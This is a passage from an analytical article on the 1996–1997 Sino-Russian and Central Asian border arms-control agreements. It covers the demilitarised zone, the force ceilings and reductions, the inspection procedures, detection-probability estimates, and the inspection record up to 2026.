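The outer edge of the zone is, in principle, 100 kilometres inland on each side, measured at right angles to the border. But a river border bends constantly, and the negotiators did not want the edge to bend with it. They therefore settled its course on 1:1,000,000 maps, marked it in red, and described it from town to town. The maps and descriptions are part of the agreement, so an officer can use them to check whether a barracks is inside the zone without measuring.

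In the eastern section, the zone extends the same distance into both countries, but the written descriptions in zakonpravo.kz place several Russian cities inside it and two Chinese cities just outside. On the Russian side, the zone includes Khabarovsk, Vladivostok, Birobidzhan and Belogorsk, and for one long stretch its edge runs 20 to 60 kilometres beyond the Trans-Siberian Railway. On the Chinese side, the edge passes 10 kilometres north-east of Jiamusi and 18 kilometres east of Mudanjiang. A Russian division in Khabarovsk would therefore count towards a ceiling, but a Chinese division in Mudanjiang would not.

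Khabarovsk and Vladivostok have a special status as sensitive areas. Troops and weapons there count towards the ceilings, but are exempt from on-site inspection.

In the west the contrast is smaller. Yining and Aksu, two sizeable towns in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, lie inside the zone. In Kyrgyzstan the zone includes Naryn but stops 13 kilometres south-east of Osh, the country's second city.

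Parts of the border were still in dispute in 1997, so the negotiators again left gaps. They drew no line in one district at the southern end, presumably because China and Tajikistan disputed the Pamirs. They agreed to correct the maps once the border was final. Another article appears to bar both sides from using the maps as evidence for their border claims, which would have allowed a government to accept a convenient line for troops without weakening its claim to an island or a valley.

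### How a side may make reductions

Each side has 24 months from the agreement's entry into force to get below its ceilings. It can reduce personnel by disbanding units, cutting their staffing or moving them out of the zone. Under the protocol, it can reduce weapons by cutting them up, blowing them up, using them as targets, converting them for civilian use, putting them on display or turning them into training aids. Equipment lost in an accident also counts if the side reports the time and place. Cutting up a combat aircraft means dividing the fuselage into three parts, and one option for a tank includes cutting the hull into two or more pieces.

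A side can also meet part of its required reductions by moving weapons out of the zone. In 1990 China had opposed counting withdrawals at all, but the 1997 agreement allows them up to a limit for each type of weapon. Withdrawal may account for at most 40 per cent of the reduction in tanks and artillery, 50 per cent in missile launchers, 20 per cent in combat helicopters and 95 per cent in armoured vehicles.

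A side that has to remove 1,000 tanks may withdraw 400, convert 50 for civilian use, turn 30 into training aids and display 10. It has to destroy the other 510, except any lost in accidents. China therefore got most of what it wanted on tanks, the weapon that matters most in a ground attack. Russia got nearly everything it wanted on armoured vehicles, because it could send 950 out of 1,000 to other regions and keep using them.

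The limits on withdrawal had military value because a destroyed tank, unlike a withdrawn one, could not return in a crisis. They were a heavy burden for only one side, because the other did not have many tanks in the zone.

### Who had to cut

The list of models in the protocol on reductions is the best evidence of what China had near the border. The Chinese entries for tanks, tactical missile launchers and combat helicopters are "none" or its equivalent. If China had no tanks in the zone, it did not have to remove any to meet the ceiling of 3,900. China did list one type of armoured personnel carrier, a few types of artillery, and the J-6, a fighter based on a Soviet design of the 1950s, along with its trainer version. The list gives models without quantities, so it does not show how many soldiers or guns China had there.

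This largely supports a commentary published in the Russian newspaper *Segodnya* the day after the signing. According to Wacker, the commentary complained that Russia would bear most of the consequences because China's troops were outside the zone. The list shows that China did have some units in the zone, but the commentary was right about heavy weapons.

Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, with their young armies, probably had nothing to cut either.

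Sources conflict on whether Russia had to cut its troops. RFE/RL reported on the day of the signing that the agreement would reduce the four former Soviet states' troops in the zone by 15 per cent, and FAS gives the same percentage for the Russian forces alone. If a 15 per cent cut brought Russia exactly to the eastern ceiling of 119,400, it had to remove about 21,000 of about 140,000 people. But according to Wacker, the newspaper *Izvestia* reported nine days before the signing that Russia was already below the agreed limits. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Defense Chief Praises Partnership with China* (1997) reported that in January the Russian defence minister, Igor Rodionov, had told his commanders that troops in the Far East were staying at their current level.

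These reports may be compatible. Many Russian units in the 1990s had far fewer soldiers than their official strength, so Russia could have abolished 15 per cent of the posts without discharging many soldiers. The cut may also have been measured from an earlier date, or Russia may have been below the limit on troops but above the limit on some weapons. FAS adds that Russia planned to make the reductions over two years as part of a general reform of its armed forces, so it would probably have made some of them without the agreement.

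The 1997 cuts were small compared with earlier ones. In 1989 Gorbachev had announced the removal of 120,000 troops from the Far East alone. The 1997 ceilings mostly made the result of that withdrawal legally binding, and so harder to reverse.

The final agreement also did not require Russia to withdraw its troops more than 100 kilometres, as Grachev had objected to doing in 1996. FAS states that the agreement creates no 100-kilometre "vacuum" and that troops remain where they are. China had apparently proposed the withdrawal, so dropping it was a substantial concession, and probably the one that made the agreement possible.

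### Equal ceilings on unequal ground

A Soviet paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive explains why Moscow had resisted a zone of equal depth. According to the paper, equal depth was fair in the west, where Soviet and Chinese forces stood at comparable distances from the border, but not in the east, where the distances differed. The paper includes draft versions of the article on the zone for the 1990 guiding principles. Equal depth appears only in a version labelled "extreme position", presumably the furthest Moscow was prepared to go, and a footnote limits it to the western section. In 1997 Russia accepted equal depth for the whole border.

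An equal zone limits most of Russia's army in the southern part of the Far East, and moving a division out of the zone means building new bases in colder, emptier country. The limit also covers troops that Russia keeps in Vladivostok because of Japan or the United States. China can keep any number of divisions in existing cities a short distance outside the zone and send them forward by rail in a crisis. Under the 1996 rules it would have to announce a large movement into the zone, but it would breach the 1997 ceilings only if its forces there exceeded them.

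The high eastern ceilings compensated Russia for this by letting it keep most of what it had. But because the ceilings were equal, China could lawfully have moved up to 3,810 tanks into an area where it had none, and Russia would have had no grounds for complaint under the agreement. Separate ceilings, set close to each side's actual forces, would have avoided this problem, but they would have put in writing that Russia was entitled to a large army on the border and China to a small one. That would have been hard to reconcile with the preamble's principle of mutual security and unpopular with the Chinese public.

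The governments dealt with the problem in the confidential memorandum, which they signed on the same day. In it China undertook not to increase its forces in the eastern part of the zone after the agreement took effect, unless exceptional circumstances, domestic or international, threatened security and stability. Even then, it had to stay within the ceilings and inform the other side. The Joint Party apparently gave the same undertaking for the western part. Both could still modernise their existing weapons. If the list of models was accurate, China's working limit for tanks in the east was therefore zero in normal times.

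The undertaking was partly known before the signing. RFE/RL (1997), citing Interfax, reported that President Yeltsin wrote to the three Central Asian leaders in February 1997 that the sides had already agreed not to deploy additional forces along the borders.

In the memorandum, each side promised restraint where its own forces were well below the ceiling, which meant China in the east and the Joint Party in the west. China made no such promise for the west, which suggests that its forces there were already near or above 11,000 people. If China had to make real cuts in 1997, it probably made them in Xinjiang, where its neighbours were the three states least able to match it.

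## Data exchange, inspections and the Joint Control Group

To check compliance with the ceilings, each side receives figures on the forces in the other's part of the border zone. It may then send small teams to a few of the listed units to verify those figures. The control protocol of the 1997 Moscow Agreement sets the rules for these visits. Most of its numbers are clear in the machine translation on zakonpravo.kz, but some rules depend on a single garbled word, so their meaning is only probable.

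### The yearly totals

The exchange of figures began with the 1996 Shanghai Agreement. Article 3 required each side to send its first figures within 60 days of the agreement's entry into force, describing its forces on the day of entry. Since then, each side has had to send new figures by 15 December every year, describing its forces as of the following 1 January. These annual figures are due about two weeks before the date they describe, so they are partly based on plans.

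The version of the agreement that the UN General Assembly circulated lacks the annex with the reporting forms, but Kazakhstan's ratification law includes it. One table covers personnel, in thousands, for the ground forces, air force, air defence aviation and border troops. The other covers the six categories of weapons that the 1997 agreement later limited, along with reconnaissance and electronic warfare aircraft and the border troops' armoured vehicles and helicopters. For each item, each side gives a figure for the eastern section, one for the western section and a total, so a yearly declaration contains 42 numbers.

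From these totals, China would learn that Russia had, say, 3,000 tanks in the eastern part of the zone, but not where they were. An inspector could not have checked such a figure without visiting every garrison in the Russian Far East. The forms also have no separate columns for each member of the Joint Party, so the western total might not show whether a tank is Kazakh or Tajik.

The annex lets each side measure the 100 kilometres from where it considers the border to be. Where the border was in dispute, the two sides could therefore report on slightly different zones. This did little harm while the figures were only for information. Once the figures had to stay below a ceiling, the sides needed a common zone, which the 1997 maps defined.

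### A register of units

The information protocol of 1997 asks for much more. Its five tables cover:

- each formation from regiment level upwards, with a registration number, its name and the headquarters directly above it;
- the place name and coordinates of each formation, its personnel, and its weapons in each category;
- storage places, with the type and quantity of weapons in each;
- places where, apparently, the sides dispose of equipment;
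- declared sites, which are the units and storage places open to inspection, each with the border crossing through which inspectors reach it.

A declared site is typically a brigade, regiment, separate battalion or air squadron that has weapons of the limited types. Border troop units are also listed. A battalion stationed 10 kilometres or more from the main base of its regiment or brigade counts as a separate site. Without this rule, a government could have declared a regiment at one location and kept some of its tanks at a distant camp that inspectors had no right to visit.

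The personnel column apparently lists authorised posts rather than the soldiers actually present. The difference was large in the Russian army of the 1990s, so finding 900 people in a regiment listed at 2,000 would not have been evidence of cheating. The host has to explain such differences when the inspection team arrives.

The sides also appear to update the register at meetings of the Joint Control Group, which oversees the agreements, by reporting changes since the previous meeting. The register is useful even before anyone inspects a unit, because inventing several dozen units is much harder than inventing one total. It lists every tank under a location and a chain of command, and a false entry has to stay consistent with the other tables and with the next year's data.

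### The duty of secrecy

Neither side may publish the exchanged data or information learned during inspections, or pass them to a third party, without the other's consent. Under the 1996 agreement, this duty of confidentiality continues even if the agreement ends, and the 1997 text appears to contain the same rule.

The lasting duty of confidentiality protects a government against a partner that leaves the agreement and then publishes the coordinates of its depots or sells them to a rival. For Russia and China, the obvious third parties were the United States and Japan. But once a government has reported a unit's position, its neighbour's general staff has that information permanently, and the duty only limits how far it spreads.

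Parliaments, journalists and governments outside the arrangement cannot compare the declared numbers with the ceilings. A side that finds the other violating the agreement cannot lawfully publish the evidence, so it has to raise the matter privately.

### How many inspections, and by whom

During the 24 months of reductions, each side could carry out up to three inspections a year in the eastern section and three in the western section. After that, the limit fell to two a year in each section. Each side also had to accept up to the same number of inspections.

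The protocol is ambiguous about what counts as one inspection. One clause counts a visit to a single site as one inspection against the quota, but another allows a team to check up to three sites during each inspection. China can visit two Russian sites a year in the east under the first clause, or six under the second.

In the west, the inspection quota belongs to the Joint Party as a whole, so Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have to agree on who goes to China and which units they visit. An order in the Presidential Library, a Russian state collection, refers to a protocol among the four on carrying out the two agreements. China has to spread its western inspections over four countries, so a particular Kyrgyz garrison may go many years without a Chinese inspection.

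Each side gives the other a list of up to 100 inspectors, with their dates and places of birth and passport numbers, and may revise the list once a year. The other side has 30 days to object to a name and have it removed. While on duty, inspectors have much of the legal protection that diplomats have, including immunity from arrest.

The confidential memorandum appears to apply the same inspection rules to the promise not to increase forces, and it lets the two sides agree on extra inspections if they need them. Russian inspectors can check one part of this promise easily because China listed no tanks in the zone. Finding a single tank in a Chinese barracks would contradict that declaration, unless the tank was there temporarily, whereas testing a declaration of 93 tanks requires a team to count all of them.

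### One inspection from notice to report

If China wanted to inspect a Russian tank regiment near Belogorsk, a town in the eastern part of the zone, the inspection would run roughly as follows.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | China sends notice with the border crossing, the arrival time, the registration number of the site and the inspectors' names |
| By day 4 | Russia confirms that it will receive the team |
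| Day 11, at the earliest | Up to seven inspectors arrive at the crossing, where a Russian escort team meets them and examines their equipment |
| Within 12 hours | The escorts bring the team to the regiment; in difficult terrain they have 18 hours |
| Up to 1 hour | The escorts hand over plans of the site and brief the team |
| Up to 24 hours | The team inspects the site |
| Within 2 hours of receiving the team's report | The escorts add any comments, and the heads of both teams sign |
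| Within 3 hours | The team leaves for another site or for the border |

Under the 1997 agreement, the inspecting side chooses the site, and the host may not refuse. It may postpone the visit only because of *force majeure*, an event beyond its control such as a flood. The 1996 Shanghai Agreement let the host decide whether to allow a visit to clear up a doubt.

Ten days' notice is the weakest point in the procedure, because the notice apparently names the sites and so allows preparation for every visit. A commander with 20 tanks too many can send them elsewhere, although satellites or local informants may notice them moving by road or rail, and the tanks have to stay away until the inspectors leave.

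Inspections do not take place at night, at weekends or on public holidays. Only one team at a time may work in a section, and at least 30 days apparently have to pass before the next one arrives. The inspecting side pays for travel to the border crossing. The host provides onward transport, food, lodging, a room to work in and medical care.

### What the inspectors can see

The team may bring maps, binoculars, cameras, voice recorders, tape measures, torches, compasses and portable computers. The escorts may keep any item at the border if the team does not need it for the inspection.

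At the regiment, the escorts hand over three copies of a site plan, which shows the site's boundaries and its position to within ten seconds of arc, or about 300 metres. They also explain any difference between the latest data and what is at the site that day. If 12 of the regiment's tanks are at another declared site, the escorts apparently have to take the inspectors to see them, so the host cannot simply claim that missing tanks are somewhere else. This applies only if inspectors reach both sites through the same border crossing.

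Inspectors may go wherever weapons limited by the agreement could be, but they have no right to enter a room whose door is two metres wide or less. The host may also keep them from looking into covered objects that measure less than two metres. These rules work well for tanks, which are more than three metres wide, but less well for the lightest howitzers subject to the agreement, which are just under two metres wide when towed.

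Inspectors can't insist on entering barracks and offices, because these have ordinary doors. They can count vehicles, but for the number of soldiers they depend largely on what their escorts tell them and what they see outdoors. The ceiling of 130,400 people, the best-known number in the agreement, is therefore the hardest for them to check.

The host may cover sensitive equipment and declare parts of a site off limits, but must keep these restrictions to a minimum. When it denies access, the escorts must state whether any weapons limited by the agreement are inside, and of what kind. If the answer were false, the inspectors would have a record of a specific false statement.

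Inspectors may photograph only large groups of equipment parked in the open, apparently of 50 items or more, and anything that they and the escorts disagree about. The host decides who takes the photographs. Photographs of disputed items go into the signed report, which also gives the place, the sites visited, and the number and type of weapons found in each category. Each side keeps one copy.

### Inspection on request

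The 1997 agreement also allows inspections on request at places that are not declared sites, because inspecting only declared sites would miss a tank battalion that a government had deliberately left off the register. These inspections can apparently include units that are not on the register because they have no weapons limited by the agreement.

As in the 1996 Shanghai Agreement, a side with doubts first asks a question, and the other side has up to seven days to reply. If the reply does not settle the matter, the side that asked can announce an inspection. It defines the area to be inspected by giving the coordinates of at least four points. The area may not exceed 16 square kilometres, and no two points in it may be more than 6 kilometres apart.

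The eastern part of the zone covers up to 430,000 square kilometres on each side, or about 27,000 squares of this size. This is too large an area to search at random, so a government can use this right only if it already knows from satellite pictures or informants almost exactly where to look. That favours Russia and China over the three Central Asian states.

The right is also slow to use. If China asked its question on 1 March, Russia could answer on 8 March. With ten days' notice, the inspectors would cross the border on 18 March at the earliest, and a battalion of tanks can leave in one night. Inspections work better for things that are hard to move, such as a new barracks or an ammunition store, though inspectors can at least establish that a unit has left.

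The text is less clear on whether the host can refuse an inspection on request. It rules out refusal only for declared sites, which suggests that the negotiators meant to treat other places differently. But the main agreement obliges the host to accept inspections up to the quota, inspections on request count towards that quota, and no clause gives the host a right to refuse. The better reading is that the host must accept, though a reluctant government would have arguments for delay, such as the rule against using doubts about compliance as a pretext for something else. Once the team arrives, the host may also limit access to sensitive points within the area.

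Each inspection on request counts against the small yearly quota, so a side with two inspections a year will hesitate to use one to check a rumour.

### Inspection of reductions

During the reduction period, inspectors could also watch the other side destroy weapons. The side carrying out the reduction had to give at least 45 days' notice of the place, dates and method, the number and type of weapons, and the declared sites they came from.

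Inspectors could visit at any time during the work. They recorded the weapons' factory serial numbers beforehand and compared them with the numbers on the remains afterwards. At each site, the host kept a register of every item's serial number and the dates on which work on it began and ended, and had to show it to the inspectors. Within five days of finishing, the host sent the other side a final statement.

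Serial numbers prevent a government from cutting up an old tank from a scrapyard outside the zone and claiming to have destroyed one from a combat regiment. Inspectors can use the numbers to identify the tank they saw, and can look for the same number if they later visit a regiment.

These checks cover weapons that a side cut up, blew up, converted for civilian use or put on display. They apparently do not cover withdrawal, which required only 30 days' notice. A government could withdraw nearly all the armoured vehicles it had to remove, and inspectors had no right to follow them out of the zone. The vehicles could lawfully go 20 or 2,000 kilometres past its edge, and the other side could confirm only that they had left their old barracks.

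### Khabarovsk and Vladivostok

Inspectors may not enter the sensitive areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, even for an inspection on request. China has no such areas. The negotiators drew the boundaries of the sensitive areas on Soviet maps at a scale of 1:500,000, twice as detailed as the maps used for the zone as a whole.

Russia probably wanted the exemption because inspectors sent to count tanks in these areas could also have seen much that was unrelated to the agreement. Khabarovsk was the headquarters of Russia's Far Eastern Military District, and Vladivostok is the headquarters of its Pacific Fleet. Russia kept whole districts closed, and China accepted this without obtaining an equivalent exemption, despite its own reputation for secrecy in arms control.

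Forces in the two areas count towards the ceilings, but China cannot check on the ground whether Russia reports them correctly. If Russia wanted to exceed the eastern ceiling for tanks, its safest option would be to put the extra ones near Vladivostok, where China could find them only through satellites and other intelligence. How much this weakens the agreement depends on how many of Russia's eastern units are in these areas, which only the confidential data would show.

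### The Joint Control Group

The Joint Control Group consists of diplomats and military specialists from both sides. It meets twice a year unless the sides agree otherwise, for up to 15 days at a time. Either side can call an extra meeting, which must take place within 15 days.

The group discusses whether the sides are complying, settles questions about the meaning of the text, and takes up disputes from inspections. It can also approve new methods of destroying weapons, change the percentage that a side may convert for civilian use, and set the format of inspection reports. If the sides can't agree on a new method of destruction, the old ones continue to apply.

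The Joint Control Group has only two sides and no neutral member, so it can decide nothing unless both agree. It cannot rule that a government has broken the agreement unless that government consents, and it cannot impose penalties. If a Chinese team reports 20 undeclared tanks and Russia maintains that they were in transit, the group can keep discussing the matter, but China's only other options would be to ask for more inspections or withdraw from the agreement.

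Regular meetings help because the same officials see each other every six months and know that the previous meeting's questions will come up again. They also let a side raise a minor discrepancy as routine business, whereas a special diplomatic note about it would look like an accusation.

In April 2026 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, sent the Joint Control Group a letter for the thirtieth anniversary of the 1996 agreement. *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, translates the group's name as the Joint Supervisory Group and describes it as responsible for both agreements.

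### Borrowing from the European treaty

Much of the control protocol resembles the inspection rules of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The European treaty's "object of verification" became the "object of control", with a nearly identical list of brigades, regiments and separate battalions. The rules on two-metre-wide doors, sensitive points and signed reports also have counterparts in the European treaty. By 1997 Russia had years of practice with these rules, and Kazakhstan was also a party to the treaty, but China had no such experience.

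The quantities differ much more than the definitions.

| Subject | 1990 European treaty | 1997 Moscow Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inspections after the reductions | 15 per cent of a state's declared sites | Two per section, however many sites there are |
| Notice | 36 hours; the team names the site after it arrives | Ten days; the notice apparently names the sites |
| Team and time on site | Up to nine people, 48 hours | Up to seven people, 24 hours |
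| Inspection of other places | Area of up to 65 square kilometres; host may refuse | Area of up to 16 square kilometres; no clear right to refuse |
| Inspection of destruction | Outside the quota | Counts towards the quota |
| Publicity | Text and ceilings public; national totals published | Text unpublished at signing; data secret |

In Europe, a state with 60 declared sites had to accept up to nine inspections a year. The border agreement requires such a state to accept two inspections, or six site visits on a generous reading. The difference in notice probably matters even more. A European host learnt which site the inspectors wanted to see only after they had entered the country, and then had hours rather than days to prepare it.

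The 1997 agreement may be stronger on paper than the European treaty on inspections of undeclared places. The European treaty lets the host refuse such an inspection if it gives reasonable assurances that the area contains none of the weapons the treaty limits.

The two systems also treat foreign troops differently. Under the European *Protocol on Inspection*, which FAS hosts online, a state that keeps forces on another's territory takes over the host's role at sites where only its own weapons are present. The 1997 protocol defines the inspected side by territory alone. Since Russia and the Central Asian states form one side, they can decide among themselves who receives Chinese inspectors at a Russian unit in Tajikistan.

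### The chance of finding a false declaration

The quotas allow a rough estimate of how likely inspectors are to visit a site with false data. The number of declared sites is secret, so the estimate has to assume one. A force at the eastern ceiling of 119,400 people, in units of about 2,000, would have about 60 units, and storage places and border troops would add more sites.

If inspectors visit *k* of N sites each year, chosen at random regardless of earlier visits, the chance that they miss the one falsified site in a given year is 1 − *k*/N. The chance that they visit it at least once in five years is therefore 1 − (1 − *k*/N)⁵.

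| Declared sites in the section (assumed) | Two site visits a year | Six site visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29% | 67% |
| 60 | 16% | 41% |
| 120 | 8% | 23% |

Under the European quota of 15 per cent of sites a year, inspectors would have a 56 per cent chance of reaching the false site within five years, however many sites there were. Never revisiting a site would improve their chances slightly at first. With 60 sites and two visits a year, the chance of reaching the false one within five years would be 17 per cent instead of 16. But a commander whose site had just been inspected would then know that inspectors would not return for decades.

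Inspectors could also visit a site and miss the falsification, particularly when they have to give ten days' notice. If they noticed it on half of their visits, which is also an assumption, the chances of detection for 60 sites would fall to 8 per cent with two visits a year and 23 per cent with six. The chance is zero in the two sensitive areas, and also for a unit that never appeared in the register, unless an inspection on request finds it.

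A government could probably hide thirty extra tanks in one regiment, but it would gain very little. They would amount to less than 1 per cent of the eastern ceiling of 3,810 tanks, too few to persuade any general to attack Russia or China.

Gaining a military advantage would require many false declarations, which are much harder to hide from inspectors. If 10 of the 60 sites each hid 30 tanks, the total excess would be 300, or about 8 per cent of the ceiling. Even with two visits a year, inspectors would have an 84 per cent chance of visiting at least one of those ten sites within five years. If they recognised the falsification only half the time, their chance of detecting it would still be 58 per cent. A build-up large enough to prepare an invasion would involve even more units, along with fuel, ammunition and trains that satellites can see.

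The estimate assumes that inspectors choose regiments at random. In practice they can choose one because a satellite picture shows new sheds or because its figures have changed oddly since the last exchange, which improves their chances of detecting cheating. The cheating side does not know what has attracted attention, and it has to hide the same tanks every year for as long as the agreement lasts.

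## What the record since 1999 shows

According to both Chinese and Russian official reports, inspectors still cross the border in both directions, more than 25 years after the first visit. It is much harder to establish whether the forces stay within the limits, because almost all information on this comes from the governments being inspected.

### Entry into force and the first visits

The 1996 Shanghai Agreement cannot have taken effect before Kazakhstan ratified it in late December 1996. The 1997 Moscow Agreement took longer. In *Transcript of Press Briefing*, Russian Foreign Ministry spokesman Rakhmanin (1999) said on 20 October 1999 that the two sides had just held a first trial inspection "in connection with the coming into force" of the agreement. He did not say exactly when it came into force, but it was probably in 1999.

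That inspection took place on 11–16 October in Primorye, the Russian region around Vladivostok. Chinese diplomats and officers visited ground troops, air force units and border guards, mainly to practise the procedure before regular inspections began in 2000. The two sides noted what had to improve and left it to the Joint Control Group, which held its first session in Beijing that November. They also planned a trial inspection in China for early 2000. According to Wacker, the Chinese defence minister, Chi Haotian, said in March 2000 that trial inspections had taken place and that the group had already held three conferences. The group normally meets twice a year, so Chi may have included preparatory meetings in his count of three in five months.

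If the agreement took effect in 1999, the 24 months allowed for reductions ended in 2001. Wacker, writing in August of that year, found hardly any information about implementation. Later official reports say that forces are below the limits but do not mention a date when either side declared its reductions complete.

The number of inspections suggests that both sides regard that phase as over. The yearly quota in each section was to fall from three to two when the phase ended. China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026) gives the current schedule as four rounds and eight inspections a year. That total matches the lower quota, with each of the two sides making two inspections in each of two sections.

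### From the Shanghai Five to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

While the inspections were starting, the presidents increasingly used their yearly summits, in Almaty (1998), Bishkek (1999) and Dushanbe (2000), to discuss trade, transport and what they called terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. Their main shared worry was Taliban-ruled Afghanistan. According to Wacker, the two-sided border forum became a multilateral one at these meetings. In June 2001 Uzbekistan, which has no border with China, joined the five in Shanghai, and the six founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). China's 2005 arms control white paper, published by China Daily (2005), credits the border agreements with starting this process. The agreements stayed outside the SCO and still have only their five original members.

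### Counting inspections and meetings

The best figure for the whole period up to 2017 comes from the Chinese army newspaper PLA Daily, as relayed by Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017). By November of that year, the two sides had carried out more than 140 inspections and held more than 30 meetings. The full quota of eight inspections a year would have made 144 from 2000 to 2017, so the two sides seem to have used nearly all of it. Xinhua also reported that troops and weapons were below the limits, and that the last round of 2017 had taken place in mid-August.

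The Joint Control Group has met less regularly. It held its 45th session in Beijing in December 2023, according to Khovar's *Tajikistan and China Chair the 45th Session of the Joint Control Group* (2023). Had it met twice a year since November 1999, that session would have been the 49th, so four sessions, or two years of meetings, are missing. The pandemic is an obvious explanation, since China kept its land borders closed to most travellers for much of 2020 to 2022, but it is unclear from the session numbers when the gaps occurred or whether inspections also stopped.

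Since then the group has been back on schedule. Du and Chu (2026), writing in PLA Daily in June 2026, mention its 50th session, which is consistent with two sessions a year. One of the meetings in between took place in Cholpon-Ata, Kyrgyzstan. CentralasianLIGHT's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025), dated 17 June 2025, cites the Russian embassy as saying of that meeting that all five states were fully implementing both agreements, troop levels were below the limits, and the year's inspections were on schedule.

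By then the 1997 agreement had outlived its original term. Wacker says it ran until 31 December 2020 and could be extended if both sides consented. If that is right, they must have agreed to extend it, but it may instead renew automatically unless a side gives notice. Either way, the two sides act as though it is in force, since they continue the inspections and cite both agreements as the legal basis. If extensions last five years, a second one began in January 2026, and that year's inspections went ahead as usual.

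In his anniversary letter of April 2026, Wang Yi called the agreements a "successful example" of how countries can build political trust and secure their borders, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's translation. The letter contains no figures and does not mention compliance. Six weeks later Liu Jinsong, the head of a Chinese inspection team, used almost the same words to PLA Daily, which suggests that such statements carry little information.

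### The four rounds of 2026

The reports on individual inspections are more useful because they name places and units. In each round, the Joint Party inspects a Chinese unit and China inspects a unit on the other side of the same stretch of border.

| Round | Border | Joint Party's inspection in China | China's inspection in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May–4 June | Russia, eastern section | Patrol boat unit of a border defence brigade | Air defence missile brigade at Birobidzhan |
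| From 9 June | Kazakhstan | Army regiment in Xinjiang | Kazakh border guard department near Chonja, planned for 15 June |
| Summer | Kyrgyzstan | Unit unknown | Unit unknown |
| 26 August–early September | Russia, eastern section | Military subdistrict of Jixi, in Heilongjiang | 338th rocket artillery brigade in Primorye |

Du and Chu describe the first round, and Wang and Gao (2026) describe the second, also in PLA Daily. The fullest account of the last two is from the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026), which also relies on PLA Daily. None of the rounds took place on the Tajik border. Because there are only two western rounds a year, at least one of the three Central Asian states must be left out each year.

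The Russian military separately confirmed both of its own inspections. Shi's *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’*, citing the Russian news agency Tass, puts the visit to the air defence unit on 2–3 June. Zvezda (2026), the Russian Defence Ministry's television channel, puts the visit to the rocket artillery unit on 26–28 August. The two armies' accounts match on the places and types of unit, so there is little reason to doubt that the inspections happen.

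The control protocol does not make clear whether a team may check one site or three on each inspection. These reports suggest the limit is one. The Russian accounts refer loosely to "facilities", but every report names only one unit per inspection. If so, China sees two Russian sites a year in the east, and the low chances of detection calculated for two visits a year are the realistic ones.

Even two visits a year would total 54 from 2000 to 2026. If Russia had 60 declared sites in the east and China chose among them at random, Chinese inspectors would by now have visited about 60 per cent of them at least once. The number of sites is an assumption, and any gap in visits during the pandemic would lower the percentage.

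Practice differs from the protocol in one respect, the size of inspection teams. Every team whose size PLA Daily reports had nine members, but the protocol allows seven inspectors. The other two may have been interpreters, or the Joint Control Group may have changed the rule.

What inspectors see varies greatly by unit. In Xinjiang, officers of the host regiment briefed them on its staffing, equipment and barracks, and the inspectors then looked at several storerooms. The team's head, a Kazakh lieutenant colonel, then signed the report. A Russian lieutenant colonel had led the Joint Party's team in the first round, so the four states apparently either take turns leading or let the state whose border is involved lead.

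The first round cannot have tested much of the weapons limits. Patrol boats and anti-aircraft missiles are not among the six categories with ceilings, so the teams could check little beyond the units' location, staffing and any armoured vehicles. The visit to the 338th brigade was more relevant to the limits, because heavy rocket launchers count as artillery.

The two sides also visited different kinds of sites. China visited a missile brigade and a rocket artillery brigade in Russia. The Joint Party visited boats and the offices, storerooms and barracks of a military subdistrict, which is a territorial command rather than a fighting formation. China may have few heavier units to inspect in its eastern zone, which would fit the absence of tanks from its 1997 equipment list. Or the Joint Party may now be picking undemanding sites. The list of declared sites would show which explanation is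 right, but it is secret.

### How far the official claims can be trusted

Every published inspection result is favourable. Sputnik reports that the weapons, staffing and positions of the 338th brigade all met the requirements, and Du and Chu use the same phrase about the brigade at Birobidzhan. According to Zvezda, the Chinese team confirmed that Russia was meeting its obligations and that the monitoring worked.

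Most of the coverage originates with two defence ministries and a foreign ministry, which all have an interest in showing that the system works, so the many reports are weaker evidence than they appear. The Tajik agency Avesta (2026) took its account of the September inspection from the Chinese Defence Ministry, even though Tajikistan took part. The report from Cholpon-Ata originated with the Russian embassy and reached CentralasianLIGHT through another news site. Wacker's study is independent, but it dates from 2001 and had to rely largely on news agencies for information on implementation.

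No government has publicly accused another of a violation. This is only weak evidence of compliance, because inspection findings are secret and a violation would be unlikely to become public. If a violation had, say, a one in ten chance of reaching the press, the lack of reports would reduce the odds that one had occurred by only a tenth.

The inspecting states also have reasons to avoid confronting China. Russia needs China's support during its war in Ukraine. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan each owe about 28 per cent of their foreign debt to China, according to Ismail's (2026) study for the French institute Ifri, *Китай в Кыргызстане и Таджикистане* ("China in Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan"). If a Tajik officer found a few undeclared vehicles in Xinjiang, his government would probably not support a protest. However, Ismail also sees a quiet rivalry between Russia and China in Central Asia, which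 gives Russian inspectors some reason to look carefully, even if they keep the results to themselves.

A large violation, such as a hidden force of several hundred tanks, is unlikely. American and Japanese analysts watch both armies by satellite, have no duty of secrecy to either, and would have good reason to publicise a Chinese build-up on the Russian border. This reasoning does not rule out small violations, such as a regiment that is 300 men over its declared strength.

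The official claims of being "below the limits" refer only to the ceilings, not to China's promise in the confidential memorandum to add no forces in the east. They would still be true if China had broken that promise by moving 500 tanks there.

### Whether the agreements caused the restraint

Full compliance by both sides would not show that the agreements kept troop numbers down. Compliance is easy when neither side wants more troops than the limit allows, which was largely the case from the beginning, since the biggest cuts came before 1997.

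Igor Sergeev, then Russia's defence minister, gave a different reason for the later cuts. At China's national defence academy in October 1998, he said that the threat of large-scale aggression against Russia had receded and that Russia would rely more on nuclear weapons while it reformed its conventional forces. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Arms Dealings Top Discussion Agenda*, that reform would leave fewer troops on the Chinese border. Russia could not afford its old army and would probably have made most of these cuts without a treaty.

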